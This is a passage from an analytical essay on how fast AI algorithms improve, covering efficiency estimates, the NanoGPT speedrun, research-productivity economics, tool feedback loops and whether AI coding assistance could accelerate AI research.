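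These figures depend on a very long extrapolation, because the models in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters. In a February 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, first author of the language model study, pointed out that an earlier version of the work used LSTM runs below 10^17 operations to draw conclusions about runs of 10^23, a million times larger. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had spent as many years tuning large ones as they have spent on transformers.

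### Byrnes's critique and the replies

Steven Byrnes goes further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), arguing that the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of the method. He imagines that developers adopt the transformer in 2018 and then change only the size of their models until 2025. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows tenfold with that increase in size, the method records a tenfold algorithmic gain over those seven years, even though nobody improved an algorithm during that time.

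Byrnes thinks that, apart from the transformer and the correct balance of parameters and text, improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to a less than tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. He says that he is not an expert and wrote the essay quickly. He first put the figure at three to five times, then raised it after readers listed many newer techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. A member of Gundlach's team replied that most of these techniques were outside the period the team had set out to explain.

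One reader defended the original estimate on the grounds that the data since 2018 include models of many sizes from different years, so the formula should in principle separate the effect of time from the effect of computation. If newer models were no better than older ones of the same size, the formula would show no progress. This is a fair point, but the main formula assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of computation at every scale, and computing budgets rose so steadily that the two effects are hard to separate. Epoch AI acknowledges in its newsletter that almost all existing estimates ignore scale dependence.

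Byrnes also gives the example of GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 using about $43,000 of computation. By early 2026, Karpathy could match its score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning algorithms 5, fuller use of the hardware 2.5, and better training text 8. Nobody has tested this breakdown, but it illustrates how a large fall in cost can come mostly from sources other than new algorithms.

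### Newer estimates

More recent studies have not narrowed the range. Epoch AI's newsletter lists central estimates for language models from 3-fold to 20-fold a year. When one study applied three methods to the same data, its main statistical model gave 6-fold a year, direct comparisons gave 10-fold and a simpler regression gave 20-fold. Ho's guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. He includes training after the initial stage, which the older estimates left out.

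The 2024 estimate of a halving time of about 8 months and Ho's guess of 3.6 months measure different things, so the gap between them does not by itself show a break in the trend. Ho writes that he does not know how fast progress was before post-training became important.

Most estimates also assume that all companies have equally good algorithms and data at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimates much too high or much too low. He estimates that the growth rate in the original study of language models could be as much as nine times too high.

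Part of the measured algorithmic progress comes from reusing existing models. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's performance and took 3% of the computation used to train BERT. Estimates usually count the computation for the small model but not for the large one, so the saving appears as algorithmic progress. Sharing trained models may therefore have steepened the measured trend without making anyone better at training a model from scratch.

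The disagreement matters for forecasts. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uncertainty about this rate accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI research could keep accelerating itself with a fixed number of chips and people.

### Faster growth in capabilities since 2024

Measuring capability directly avoids having to know how much computation each model used. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases, reaching 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. This lets them compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, through other models whose benchmarks overlap with theirs. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year (interval 0.45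 to 0.67), roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024, at about 15 points a year instead of about 8. The faster pace seems to have lasted. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

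This is a clearer break than any in the estimates of algorithmic progress, but capability can rise for many reasons. The leading explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024. Epoch AI's newsletter cites an estimate that early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics tests by as much as they would have with ten times the training computation. That alone would be a one-time jump, but it could look like a faster trend if developers kept extending the method.

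Ho gives more weight to data. Companies now spend billions of dollars on expert-written examples, synthetic text and practice tasks for reinforcement learning. He notes that capabilities kept rising in the year before he wrote even though training computation had not grown much, which better data explains more easily than algorithms that need larger training runs. Developers may also have trained their models specifically for benchmarks, which would raise the index more than it raised the models' usefulness.

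AI coding tools could have contributed later, but they are a poor explanation for a change that began in April 2024, when they mostly suggested lines or short functions.

The size of the break also depends on where the comparison starts. Among the models that Ho, Denain and colleagues list, the best score rose from 1.60 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 1.67 for Claude 3 Opus a year later. Over the next 17 months it rose about ten times as fast, reaching 2.65 with GPT-5. But GPT-4 was a large advance on earlier models, so the year after its release was likely to look slow.

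### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The model began as a copy of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. We can trace every gain to its source because each record comes with its code and a description of the changes. The contest measures time instead of operations, so a framework that makes better use of the chips directly improves the result.

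Most of the speedup came from fairly simple changes. One analysis sorted the records by how hard their ideas would have been to find. Shallow changes, such as adjusting a setting or switching to a new library, and moderate ones, which took some expertise, together produced about a 21-fold speedup. Deeper ideas multiplied that by about 1.5, bringing the total to 31-fold. In the same analysis, techniques that contributors took directly from papers or libraries account for a 6.7-fold speedup, techniques they adapted for 3-fold, and ideas that originated in the contest for 1.6-fold.

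Some of these gains came from new versions of PyTorch. The twelfth record adopted FlexAttention soon after its release and gained about 30%. According to Byrnes, upgrading to a newer version of PyTorch gained another 9%. Together, the two changes made training about 1.4 times faster, which is half of one of the five halvings in training time that make up the whole speedup. Engineers elsewhere had done the difficult work, and the contestants mainly had to adopt the new tools.

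The contest probably overstates how much simple changes matter in research generally. It started from an old design, so many early records came from adding techniques the field already had. The records also omit failed attempts, and an idea that helps a model of this size may be useless in one a thousand times larger. Some ideas did carry over, however. Muon, a parameter-update method from the third record, was later used to train Kimi K2, one of the largest open-weight models of its time.

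A reader of Byrnes's essay ran a statistical test for a break in the sequence of records. The test found the strongest break at the twelfth record, which adopted FlexAttention, but progress per record was slower after it. The evidence is weak, because the published account is a summary by Google's Gemini model and the test ordered the records by number instead of date. Still, a slowdown is what one would expect if contributors used up the easiest improvements faster than shorter runs helped them find new ones.

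## What a steady trend shows when ideas get harder to find

Even if better data showed that the pace of algorithmic progress barely changed between 2012 and 2023, the tools introduced in those years could still have sped it up. Graphics processors, frameworks and shared checkpoints saved researchers a great deal of time. Researchers usually find the easiest improvements first, so progress might have slowed down without better tools, just as a mine that has to dig deeper every year may need better drills to keep its output steady.

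### Progress per researcher

Economists have a simple way to account for this. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, split the pace of progress into two parts:

rate of progress = research productivity × number of researchers

Research productivity is the rate of progress, in percent per year, divided by the number of researchers. It is calculated this way because nobody observes it directly.

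Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, which they treat as steady growth of 35% a year. To measure the effort behind it, they added up the research spending of 41 companies that make chips or chipmaking equipment, then divided the total by the average income of men with a college degree to get the number of researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the growth rate of transistor counts stayed the same, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or by 6.8% a year. If each researcher had remained as productive as in 1971, the number of transistors on a chip would have been doubling every 40 days by 2014.

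The factor depends on whose spending is counted. When Bloom and colleagues counted only the part of each company's spending that seemed to go to semiconductors, judging by its patents, they found that productivity fell eightfold. A broader measure gave a 26-fold fall. Counting only Intel's spending gave a 347-fold fall, but that mostly reflects Intel's own growth, since it accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971.

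"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also reports declines in research productivity in farming, medicine and the US economy as a whole, where research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s without any increase in productivity growth. The paper defines an idea as something that improves productivity by a fixed percentage, and acknowledges that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

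### Besiroglu's thesis on machine learning

Tamay Besiroglu, who later worked on the estimates of algorithmic progress for image classifiers and language models, applied the same accounting to machine learning in a 2020 master's thesis. The economist Matt Clancy describes the thesis in What's New Under the Sun's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*. Besiroglu measured research effort by counting the different authors who published on each subject, using Web of Science and the preprint site arXiv. He then used a statistical model to estimate how research productivity had changed from results on 93 benchmarks, 56 of them in computer vision.

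In computer vision, research effort rose about tenfold but scores did not improve any faster, so improvement per researcher must have fallen about tenfold. Besiroglu found a similar pattern in language processing and in machine learning on graphs, which are networks of linked items such as the atoms in a molecule.

The estimate of a tenfold rise in effort is probably too high. It counts a student who helps with one paper as much as a professor who works in the field full time. If nine newcomers joined for every original researcher and each newcomer contributed half as much, effort rose only 5.5-fold. Posting papers on arXiv also became more common, so some authors who seem new may already have been working in the field.

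Benchmark scores are hard to convert into a rate of progress. Suppose a classifier's error rate falls from 16% to 8% in two years and from 8% to 4% in the next two. Its accuracy rises by eight percentage points and then by four, so progress seems to slow. But the error rate halves both times, so by that measure progress is steady. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, warn that it is often unclear whether to use a measure itself, its logarithm or its exponential, and the choice can decide whether research productivity seems to fall.

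Scores also rise when people train larger models, so part of the improvement in Besiroglu's benchmarks came from hardware and spending. Each researcher's contribution through better methods may therefore have fallen more than the scores suggest.

### Adding a tool factor

Research productivity combines how easy ideas are to find with how well equipped researchers are to find them. To separate the two, let T be the tool factor, the research speedup that each researcher gets from tools introduced since the start of the period:

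rate of progress = ease of finding ideas × T × number of researchers

If the number of researchers grows tenfold and progress stays constant, the product of ease and T must have fallen tenfold, but many combinations of ease and T give the same product.

| Tool factor T | Fall in the ease of finding ideas | Pace if everyone went back to the old tools |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10-fold | Unchanged |
| 2 | 20-fold | Half |
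| 5 | 50-fold | One fifth |

Every row produces the same straight line on a chart of progress. If T is 1, the tools did little for progress, perhaps because coding and waiting were not what held researchers back. If T is 2 or 5, the tools kept progress steady while ideas became much harder to find. *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, a short essay, takes this second view of technology in general, arguing that ideas get harder to find, people get better at finding them, and growth depends on the balance.

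Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation language models need for a given result halves every 8.4 months. At that pace it falls about 380-fold in six years, whereas at half the pace it would have fallen only about 20-fold.

Neither end of the table is very plausible. T is unlikely to be exactly 1, because researchers chose to adopt these tools and probably put at least some of the time they saved into useful work. T can be high only if ideas became harder to find extremely quickly. If the tenfold growth in researchers took ten years, a T of 1 already means that ease fell by about 20% a year, three times as fast as research productivity fell for Moore's law. A T of 5 means that it fell by more than 30% a year. Such a steep decline is still possible, because Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity may fall fastest where research effort rises fastest.

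The calculation also assumes that ten times as many researchers would find ten times as many ideas if the ideas were equally easy to find. They may find fewer because some will duplicate each other's work. In one check, Bloom and colleagues raise the number of researchers to the power of 3/4, which turns a tenfold increase into a 5.6-fold one. If T is 2, ideas would then have become 11 times harder to find instead of 20. This adjustment doesn't make T any easier to determine.

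### Research tools as capital

One objection to the whole method is that progress may be linear. Clancy imagines a cook who invents one new recipe a year. The number of recipes grows by 10% a year when there are ten, but by only 1% when there are 100. The cook is as inventive as ever, so it seems wrong to say recipes have become harder to find.

Clancy replies that the growth models Bloom and colleagues were testing allow for this, because they treat research as a combination of people and equipment, and the equipment improves as the economy grows. Suppose that by the time there are 100 recipes, the economy is ten times as productive and the cook's kitchen and library are ten times as good. If the cook now invents ten recipes a year, the total still grows by 10% a year.

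A chart of the cook's progress would show a perfectly steady trend, even though the tools would account for nine tenths of the current pace. With the old kitchen, growth would be only 1% a year.

The same reasoning applies to Moore's law. In 1971 engineers still did much of a chip's layout by hand, but by 2014 they had software to arrange billions of transistors. Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by income, not by the price of equipment, so any benefit from better equipment counts as higher research productivity. They make a similar point about ideas borrowed from other industries, which would also raise measured productivity. Productivity still fell 18-fold, so if the software helped at all, improvements must have become more than 18 times harder to find.

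Machine learning researchers' equipment improved much faster than the rest of the economy. Erdil and colleagues list better equipment and more computation for experiments among the causes of progress that a count of researchers can miss. Suppose the number of researchers rose tenfold, the computation for experiments rose a thousandfold, and both matter equally. The combined input then rose 100-fold, the square root of 10 × 1,000. If the rate of progress stayed constant, ideas became 100 times harder to find, though counting only researchers would suggest a factor of ten.

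### Why a helpful tool may leave no lasting bend

A tool could also speed up progress for a few years and then seem to stop helping. This follows from a formula that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 and that Erdil and colleagues use in their study:

rate of progress = θ × I^λ / A^β

I is the research input, such as the number of researchers, and A is the level of technology. θ is a constant. λ measures how much extra researchers help, and is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as technology advances.

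Suppose λ is 1 and progress is steady because the growing number of researchers exactly offsets the growing difficulty. A new tool then doubles every researcher's output overnight. Progress becomes twice as fast, but researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. By the time the number of researchers has doubled, progress is only a third faster than before the tool arrived, and by the time it has grown tenfold, only 5% faster.

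The field does stay ahead of where it would have been without the tool. Doubling everyone's output has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers, so the lead eventually equals the time the number of researchers would have taken to double. If that number grows tenfold in a decade, the lead is about three years. A search for a lasting change in the slope could miss this lead entirely, even with perfect data.

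The formula also implies that the earlier comparison of 380-fold and 20-fold overstates the difference. With worse tools, researchers would have made less progress and would still have had easier ideas left to find, so the gap in pace would have narrowed over time.

All this depends on λ and β, which are very hard to estimate. In US data from 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research input by 5.15%. Dividing productivity growth by input growth gives about 0.27, a rough estimate of λ/β. But the two series rose together so smoothly, with a correlation of 0.974, that Erdil and colleagues consider the 67 years of data only about as informative as three independent observations for estimating λ and β separately.

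They could not even reject that λ is zero, which would mean that research input has no effect on productivity. They do not claim that this is true, but they do say that anyone who thinks researchers matter needs other grounds for thinking so. The record for machine learning is much shorter, and researchers, computation and tools all grew at once over that period. If T were added to the formula, statisticians would have to separate the effect of one more rising series from the effects of the others.

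### The case that ideas are not getting harder to find

Bloom and colleagues' data also fit explanations other than their own. The blog post *Against the Burden of Knowledge* compares the economy to a car that burns more fuel every year without accelerating any faster. Increasing drag would explain this, but the post argues that other causes could too.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tested one alternative by measuring ideas separately from growth. They linked US patents to census records of companies and found that the number of patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. They also estimated that a company that doubled its research spending could expect about 20% more patents at the start of the period and about 40% more by the end. These estimates do not prove that the extra spending caused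 the extra patents, but they are hard to reconcile with a steep fall in research productivity.

The patents don't seem to have become more trivial either. The magazine Asterisk reports that companies now get three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977. A breakthrough patent is one whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Asterisk argues that markets have become worse at turning inventions into growth, because productive companies don't win customers from less productive ones as readily as they used to.

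Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, reach a similar conclusion from US manufacturing data for 1976 to 2018. They find that the returns to research rose sharply, but that its results became obsolete faster as companies competed more intensely on technology.

These findings weaken the general claim that ideas get harder to find, but they are less informative about whether tools helped. Inventors in 2017 had far better computers and instruments than inventors in 1977. They could have produced more patents per dollar even if inventing had become harder, provided their tools improved faster than the difficulty grew. Fort and colleagues also acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that unpatented ideas may have become harder to find.

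The argument about markets applies poorly to machine learning benchmarks. A better image classifier can set a record score whether or not anyone buys it, so weak competition between companies cannot explain why scores did not rise any faster with ten times as many authors.

A better explanation would be that many of those authors were not trying to raise benchmark scores. Some worked on medical images, for example, or on making models small enough for a phone. Clancy considers a similar objection to the figures for chips, and replies that the share of research aimed at packing in more transistors would need to have fallen from 100% to about 5%. In computer vision, the share of authors working on benchmark scores would need to have fallen by nine tenths to explain the whole decline in productivity. That seems too much, but a fall by half is easy to believe, and it would reduce the decline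 from tenfold to fivefold.

Some separate evidence also points to growing difficulty. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?*, a forum post, reports that teams grew and AI papers cited more work between 1983 and 2023, and concludes that researchers have to learn more before they can contribute. But larger experiments also need larger teams, and online search has made it easier to find papers to cite.

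### Measuring the tool factor directly

To tell whether T is 1 or 2, researchers would have to measure either T or the difficulty of finding ideas separately, because better data on overall progress would not be enough.

One way to separate a tool's effect from the growing difficulty of finding ideas is to compare people with and without the tool in the same years, since both groups face the same remaining ideas. The Kinect study did this and found a 9% gain for established researchers, which implies a T of about 1.09 for that tool if papers are a fair measure of progress. The method probably understates the benefit to a whole field, because researchers without the tool can still learn from the discoveries of those who have it.

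A randomised trial could give today's researchers the same problems but let only half of them use modern tools, while the other half derived gradients by hand and used chips from 2010. As Luu's database query suggests, T would be higher for the projects people choose now than for those they chose in 2010.

Records of experiments could help measure both T and the difficulty of finding ideas. Suppose that in 2012 a typical researcher ran 50 experiments a year and one in 25 led to an improvement, so each researcher made two improvements a year. Ten years later there are ten times as many researchers but the same total number of improvements a year, so each researcher makes one every five years. If they still run 50 experiments a year, the success rate has fallen to one in 250, which would suggest that tools did little. If their tools let them run 500, it has fallen to one in 2,500, which would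 suggest that tools compensated for much of the growing difficulty.

Faster runs lead researchers to test more doubtful ideas, so a lower success rate would not prove that ideas had become harder to find. To correct for this, researchers could write down how likely they think each idea is to work before testing it, and compare the success rates of ideas that seemed equally promising in different years.

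Few laboratories publish their failed experiments, but the open-source chess program Stockfish comes close to providing the record needed. Its developers test proposed changes on computers lent by volunteers and publish the results, including the failures. Erdil and colleagues chart the program's efficiency from 2013 to 2024 and show a sudden jump in 2020, when the developers added a neural network. The test records could show whether successful changes became rarer, and whether the neural network gave the developers a new supply of easy improvements.

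## Tools that help to build better tools

A tool could offset the growing difficulty of research for much longer if it also helped people build its successor. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the future of AI, illustrates the difference between such feedback and a one-off gain with a man who earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. If he buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 of interest it pays each year, his income rises to $100,500 and stays there. If he puts the interest into more bonds, his income keeps rising, and each rise makes the next one larger.

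A compiler translates programs into machine instructions, and an optimising compiler also makes the translated programs run faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can compile its own code. It might then run 50% faster, but it would still make the same improvements to every program it compiles, so compiling itself again would gain nothing.

Compilers also save labour for the people who write the next compiler, who can use a high-level language instead of machine instructions. This feedback weakens because each tool leaves less accidental work for the next one to remove, as with the 100-hour program.

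### Feedback that fades and feedback that lasts

Suppose a new tool makes toolmakers 10% more productive, and they use the extra output to improve the tool again. Let k be the ratio of each gain to the one before. The table adds up the gains, in percentage points, for two values of k.

| Generation | Gain, k = 0.5 | Total, k = 0.5 | Gain, k = 1.1 | Total, k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
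| 2 | 5 | 15 | 11 | 21 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 12.1 | 33.1 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 19.4 | 14.6 | 61.1 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 20.0 | 23.6 | 159.4 |

If k is 0.5, the total gain never passes 20%. For any k below 1, feedback multiplies the first gain by at most 1/(1 − k). A k of 0.9 would eventually raise an initial 10% gain to nearly 100%, so feedback can be valuable even if it fades. If k is 1.1, the gains keep growing for as long as k stays above 1.

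In practice, it may be hard to tell whether a technology's k is above or below 1. After three generations, the total is 27% if k is 0.9 and 33% if it is 1.1, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. The value of k can also fall as people use up the easy improvements. Burtsev (2026) includes this effect in a mathematical model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, where feedback sustains itself only if it is stronger than the rate at which further progress gets harder. In the simplest version, more money or researchers speed up progress without changing whether the feedback sustains itself, so rapid progress is poor evidence that it does.

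### Chip design software

Engineers use computers to design the chips for the next computers, so chip design looks like an obvious case of feedback. The semiconductor industry's joint roadmap, ITRS, tried to estimate how much the software helps. ITRS's *2001 Design* (2001) put the cost of designing a chip for a handheld computer at about $15 million, compared with $342 million if design technology had not improved since 1993. Semiconductor Engineering's *Avoiding A $7.7B Chip Design Cost* reports an ITRS estimate of $40 million to design a consumer chip in 2011, compared with $7.7 billion without the advances of 1993 to 2009.

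These comparisons imply savings of about 23-fold and 190-fold, but they are not measurements. According to *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology* (2016), the ITRS model assigns each new technology a forecast or calibrated productivity gain. Design & Reuse's *DAC 2011* (2011) reports complaints that the well-known ITRS chart of design costs used one company's data on a single design. Nobody would have spent $7.7 billion designing one consumer chip. As with Luu's database query, the estimate assumes people would have used old tools for a job they took on only because they had new ones.

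Designing a chip takes more work than it used to, even with better design software. SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer From RTL to Silicon* estimates that chip complexity grows about 50% a year and design productivity about 20%. At those rates, the effort needed for each new chip grows by 25% a year and doubles roughly every three years. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a stricter test for AI systems that improve themselves, in which each system must help produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work. Chip design software has been extremely useful, but it falls short of that standard because it has not kept up with the growing difficulty of designing chips.

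The figures also don't separate the contribution of faster chips from that of better software. To isolate the effect of the chips, Yudkowsky imagined that Intel's engineers in 2008 had to use computers from 1998, or received computers from 2018 in sealed boxes so that they couldn't learn how the computers worked. He guessed that the time for chips to double in power would change from 18 months to 19 with the older computers, or to 17 with the newer ones.

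A former Intel employee commented that this estimate was far too small. Engineers relied on simulations, so their progress was probably almost proportional to their computing power. With computers from ten years ahead, they might complete a design hundreds of times faster. Design cycles had stayed about the same length because chips had become hundreds of times more complex. The commenter assumed that manufacturing processes, which limit how many transistors fit on a chip, would improve no faster. Both estimates are guesses, but the reply shows how strong feedback between computing power and chip design could still produce only a steady trend.

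### The argument over Engelbart's team

Yudkowsky's thought experiment was part of a late 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson about whether an AI could improve itself quickly enough to leave the rest of the world behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the blog posts from the debate.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that kept its best tools to itself and used them to build better ones, until it could dominate most industries. He accepted that tools often improve one another, but argued that these bursts of improvement usually run out. By his count, no more than three such bursts in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

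Robin Hanson knew of no one who had come closer to the UberTool plan than the engineer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for intellectual work. He understood years before others what many of those tools would look like, and he had a skilled team to build them. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext, the linked documents that later became the basis of the web.

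Engelbart's team never pulled far ahead of anyone else. In *Friendly Teams*, Hanson recounts that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the group dispersed. Its tools did not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that seeing a demonstration of modern software would have helped the team much, because a good tool also needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should do any better.

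Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have outpaced the rest of the world, but attributed this to weak feedback, meaning that his tools did little to speed up the development of better ones. A text editor helps people type up ideas, but the brain does most of the work of coming up with them. Suppose Engelbart expected the editor to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold the share of their effort spent struggling with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2%, and only some of that would go into better tools. Engelbart's team also depended on outsiders for most of its progress. If a group produces only 1% of the advances it uses, making the group 50% more productive speeds up those advances by only 0.5%.

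Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about how much computers help. Yudkowsky had suggested an advantage of about 10%. Hanson asked whether he thought a modern office worker was only 10% more productive than one with the tools of the 1950s, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that computers helped far more with some tasks, such as difficult integrals, but that his figure referred to making people more intelligent. He said ordinary office work mattered little to the argument because it does not produce better tools. One commenter with office experience guessed that modern staff might be only a third as productive as their grandparents' generation, because they generated many rough answers instead of working out one correct one.

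Nobody offered any measurements. For people who build computer tools, 10% seems far too low, since no one could design a modern chip on paper. But k depends on how much a slightly better computer speeds up the next improvement, and even a hundredfold advantage over the 1950s would only show the difference between having computers and having none. It would not prove that the feedback sustains itself, because toolmakers could become a hundred times more productive over fifty years with k below 1, as long as new people and money kept coming in.

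### Could an industry do what a team could not?

Several commenters objected that Engelbart's plan had worked on a larger scale, because the computing industry as a whole used each generation of computers, editors and networks to build the next. One doubted that anyone could place two billion transistors on a chip without the latest processors. In the commenters' view, society was the self-improving system, and the explosion was already under way. Yudkowsky agreed that humanity was growing explosively compared with the rest of nature, but replied that the debate was about whether a single project could grow that way compared with humanity.

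Burtsev's model shows how the commenters could be right about the industry even though Engelbart's team failed. Suppose that any gain at one of two companies leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large at that company and, through its products and published methods, a gain 0.5 times as large at the other. Either company's progress would fade if it worked alone, but with both companies, each gain leads to new gains totalling 1.1 times its size, so their progress sustains itself.

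The real industry's tools probably did much to improve one another, but not enough to pass that threshold as progress became harder. If feedback between tools had been enough to sustain the pace of Moore's law, the industry would not have needed the 18-fold increase in researchers that Bloom and colleagues found.

### Measuring each link

Instead of guessing the strength of the whole loop, Cunningham and colleagues split it into parts that someone could measure separately. They ask whether AI progress would accelerate even if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stayed fixed. In their model, it would if

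return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. The product plays the same role as k in the earlier example.

The return to research can be estimated by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If both are assumed to triple each year, the return is 1. The effect of better algorithms on capability can be measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which 1% more effective compute adds about 0.065 points.

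These two figures determine how much a one-point gain in a model's score must raise research effort to produce another gain of the same size. The threshold is about 15%. With a return of 1, a 15% increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, which adds 15 × 0.065 points, or roughly one.

Cunningham and colleagues call the response of research effort to capability the hardest of the three to measure, and they have almost no direct evidence for it. Their rough estimate starts from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. They compare a recent model with one from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any gain. The recent model scored 16 points higher. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which corresponds to a k of about 0.6.

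They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, and conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

That conclusion depends on the assumed pace of algorithmic progress, which Ho guesses is tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 instead of 1, because the model compares growth rates on a logarithmic scale. The threshold then falls to about 7%, below the same 9% estimate. In a note for METR, Cunningham and his coauthor Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration.

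A product above 1 might not last, either. Suppose training involves two processes that each take half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computation to zero, total efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also describe slower feedback loops, in which better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data.

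### Feedback from past machine learning tools

No one seems to have measured k for graphics processors, frameworks, rented accelerators or shared checkpoints. The available studies look at how these tools affected training runs, publications or company values, not at how much they sped up work on the next tool.

Machine learning frameworks probably did little to help developers build better frameworks. Automatic differentiation spares researchers from deriving gradients, but building a framework is mostly ordinary software engineering. Better gradients in Theano would have been of little use to PyTorch's developers, though they could learn from its design. Renting accelerators also does little to help anyone build better ones.

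Graphics processors had a clearer feedback loop, which worked mainly through sales. They made neural networks useful, companies bought more processors, and Nvidia could spend the revenue on better designs. Demand for games and general advances in chip manufacturing also contributed to better processors, so sales figures alone cannot establish how strong the loop was. In 2021, Google researchers reported a more direct link, using a neural network to help lay out a new TPU. Other researchers disputed whether the method beat existing software, and layout is only one stage of making a chip.

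Shared checkpoints are the most promising candidate, because developers can use one model to make another. DistilBERT, for example, was trained on BERT's outputs, but it was smaller and slightly worse, and there is no evidence that it made the next improvement easier to find. Models that write training text for their successors could create a stronger feedback loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that AI may differ from earlier technologies by replacing people in a growing share of research, so that each advance speeds up more of the work.

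The studies that Cunningham and colleagues cite suggest that, for software and AI algorithms as a whole, past discoveries do not speed up new ones enough to sustain acceleration by themselves. But these long-run averages, like the estimates of research productivity, cannot isolate the effect of any one tool.

A company could test a tool by giving similar teams different versions of it and asking each team to build the same improvement for the next version. Comparing two versions would show whether the newer one saves time, but the company would need at least three to see whether the savings are growing or shrinking.

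## The argument from past tools to AI coding assistance

The history of graphics processors, frameworks, rented accelerators and shared checkpoints suggests a simple forecast for AI coding assistance:

1. Earlier tools greatly cut the engineering time that experiments took.
2. Algorithmic progress did not visibly accelerate.
3. AI coding assistance is a tool of the same kind.
4. AI coding assistance will therefore speed up research only modestly.

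All three premises are open to serious objections, and measurements from 2025 and 2026 now allow a direct check of the conclusion.

### The two premises about the past

It is well established that the earlier tools saved time on single tasks. A GPU trained large layers up to 73 times faster than a CPU, and automatic differentiation spared researchers from deriving gradients by hand. But whole projects may not have become much shorter. Researchers used most of the GPU speedup to train larger networks, and nobody recorded how many hours frameworks saved.

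A defender of the forecast can reply that researchers may likewise spend the time they save with AI on bigger experiments. That is plausible, but there are few close precedents. Of the four earlier tools, only frameworks mainly saved programming labour, and their effect on whole projects is unknown.

Even if progress did not visibly accelerate, the tools may have sped it up. The data on language models would show a speedup only if it were about threefold or more, and nobody knows how fast progress would have been without the tools.

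If past tools merely made up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, AI assistance may do the same, and the visible pace of progress will stay on trend even if every researcher becomes twice as productive. This holds only if AI assistance improves and spreads about as gradually as the earlier tools did. A tool that doubled everyone's output within a year would noticeably speed up progress before the growing difficulty offset the gain.

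Four tools are also a small sample, and because they spread among the same people in the same years, they provide little more evidence than a single tool would. This evidence makes a lasting tenfold speedup from a similar tool look unlikely, but it isn't enough to predict whether the speedup would be 1.1x or 2x.

### AI assistance beside the earlier tools

| Tool | Stage it shortens | Effect on computation | Newcomers | One-off or still improving | Who has access |
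|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors | Running | Adds a great deal | Some, since a few cards could replace a large cluster | Improves with each generation of chips | Anyone who can afford a card, but companies own the largest clusters |
| Frameworks | Coding and debugging | Little, apart from fuller use of chips | Probably many, though nobody has isolated the effect | One large step, then smaller ones | Everyone, free |
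| Rented accelerators | The wait before running | Adds some for people without their own machines | Many, for small experiments | Mostly one-off, apart from better chips | Anyone who can pay, with small free allowances |
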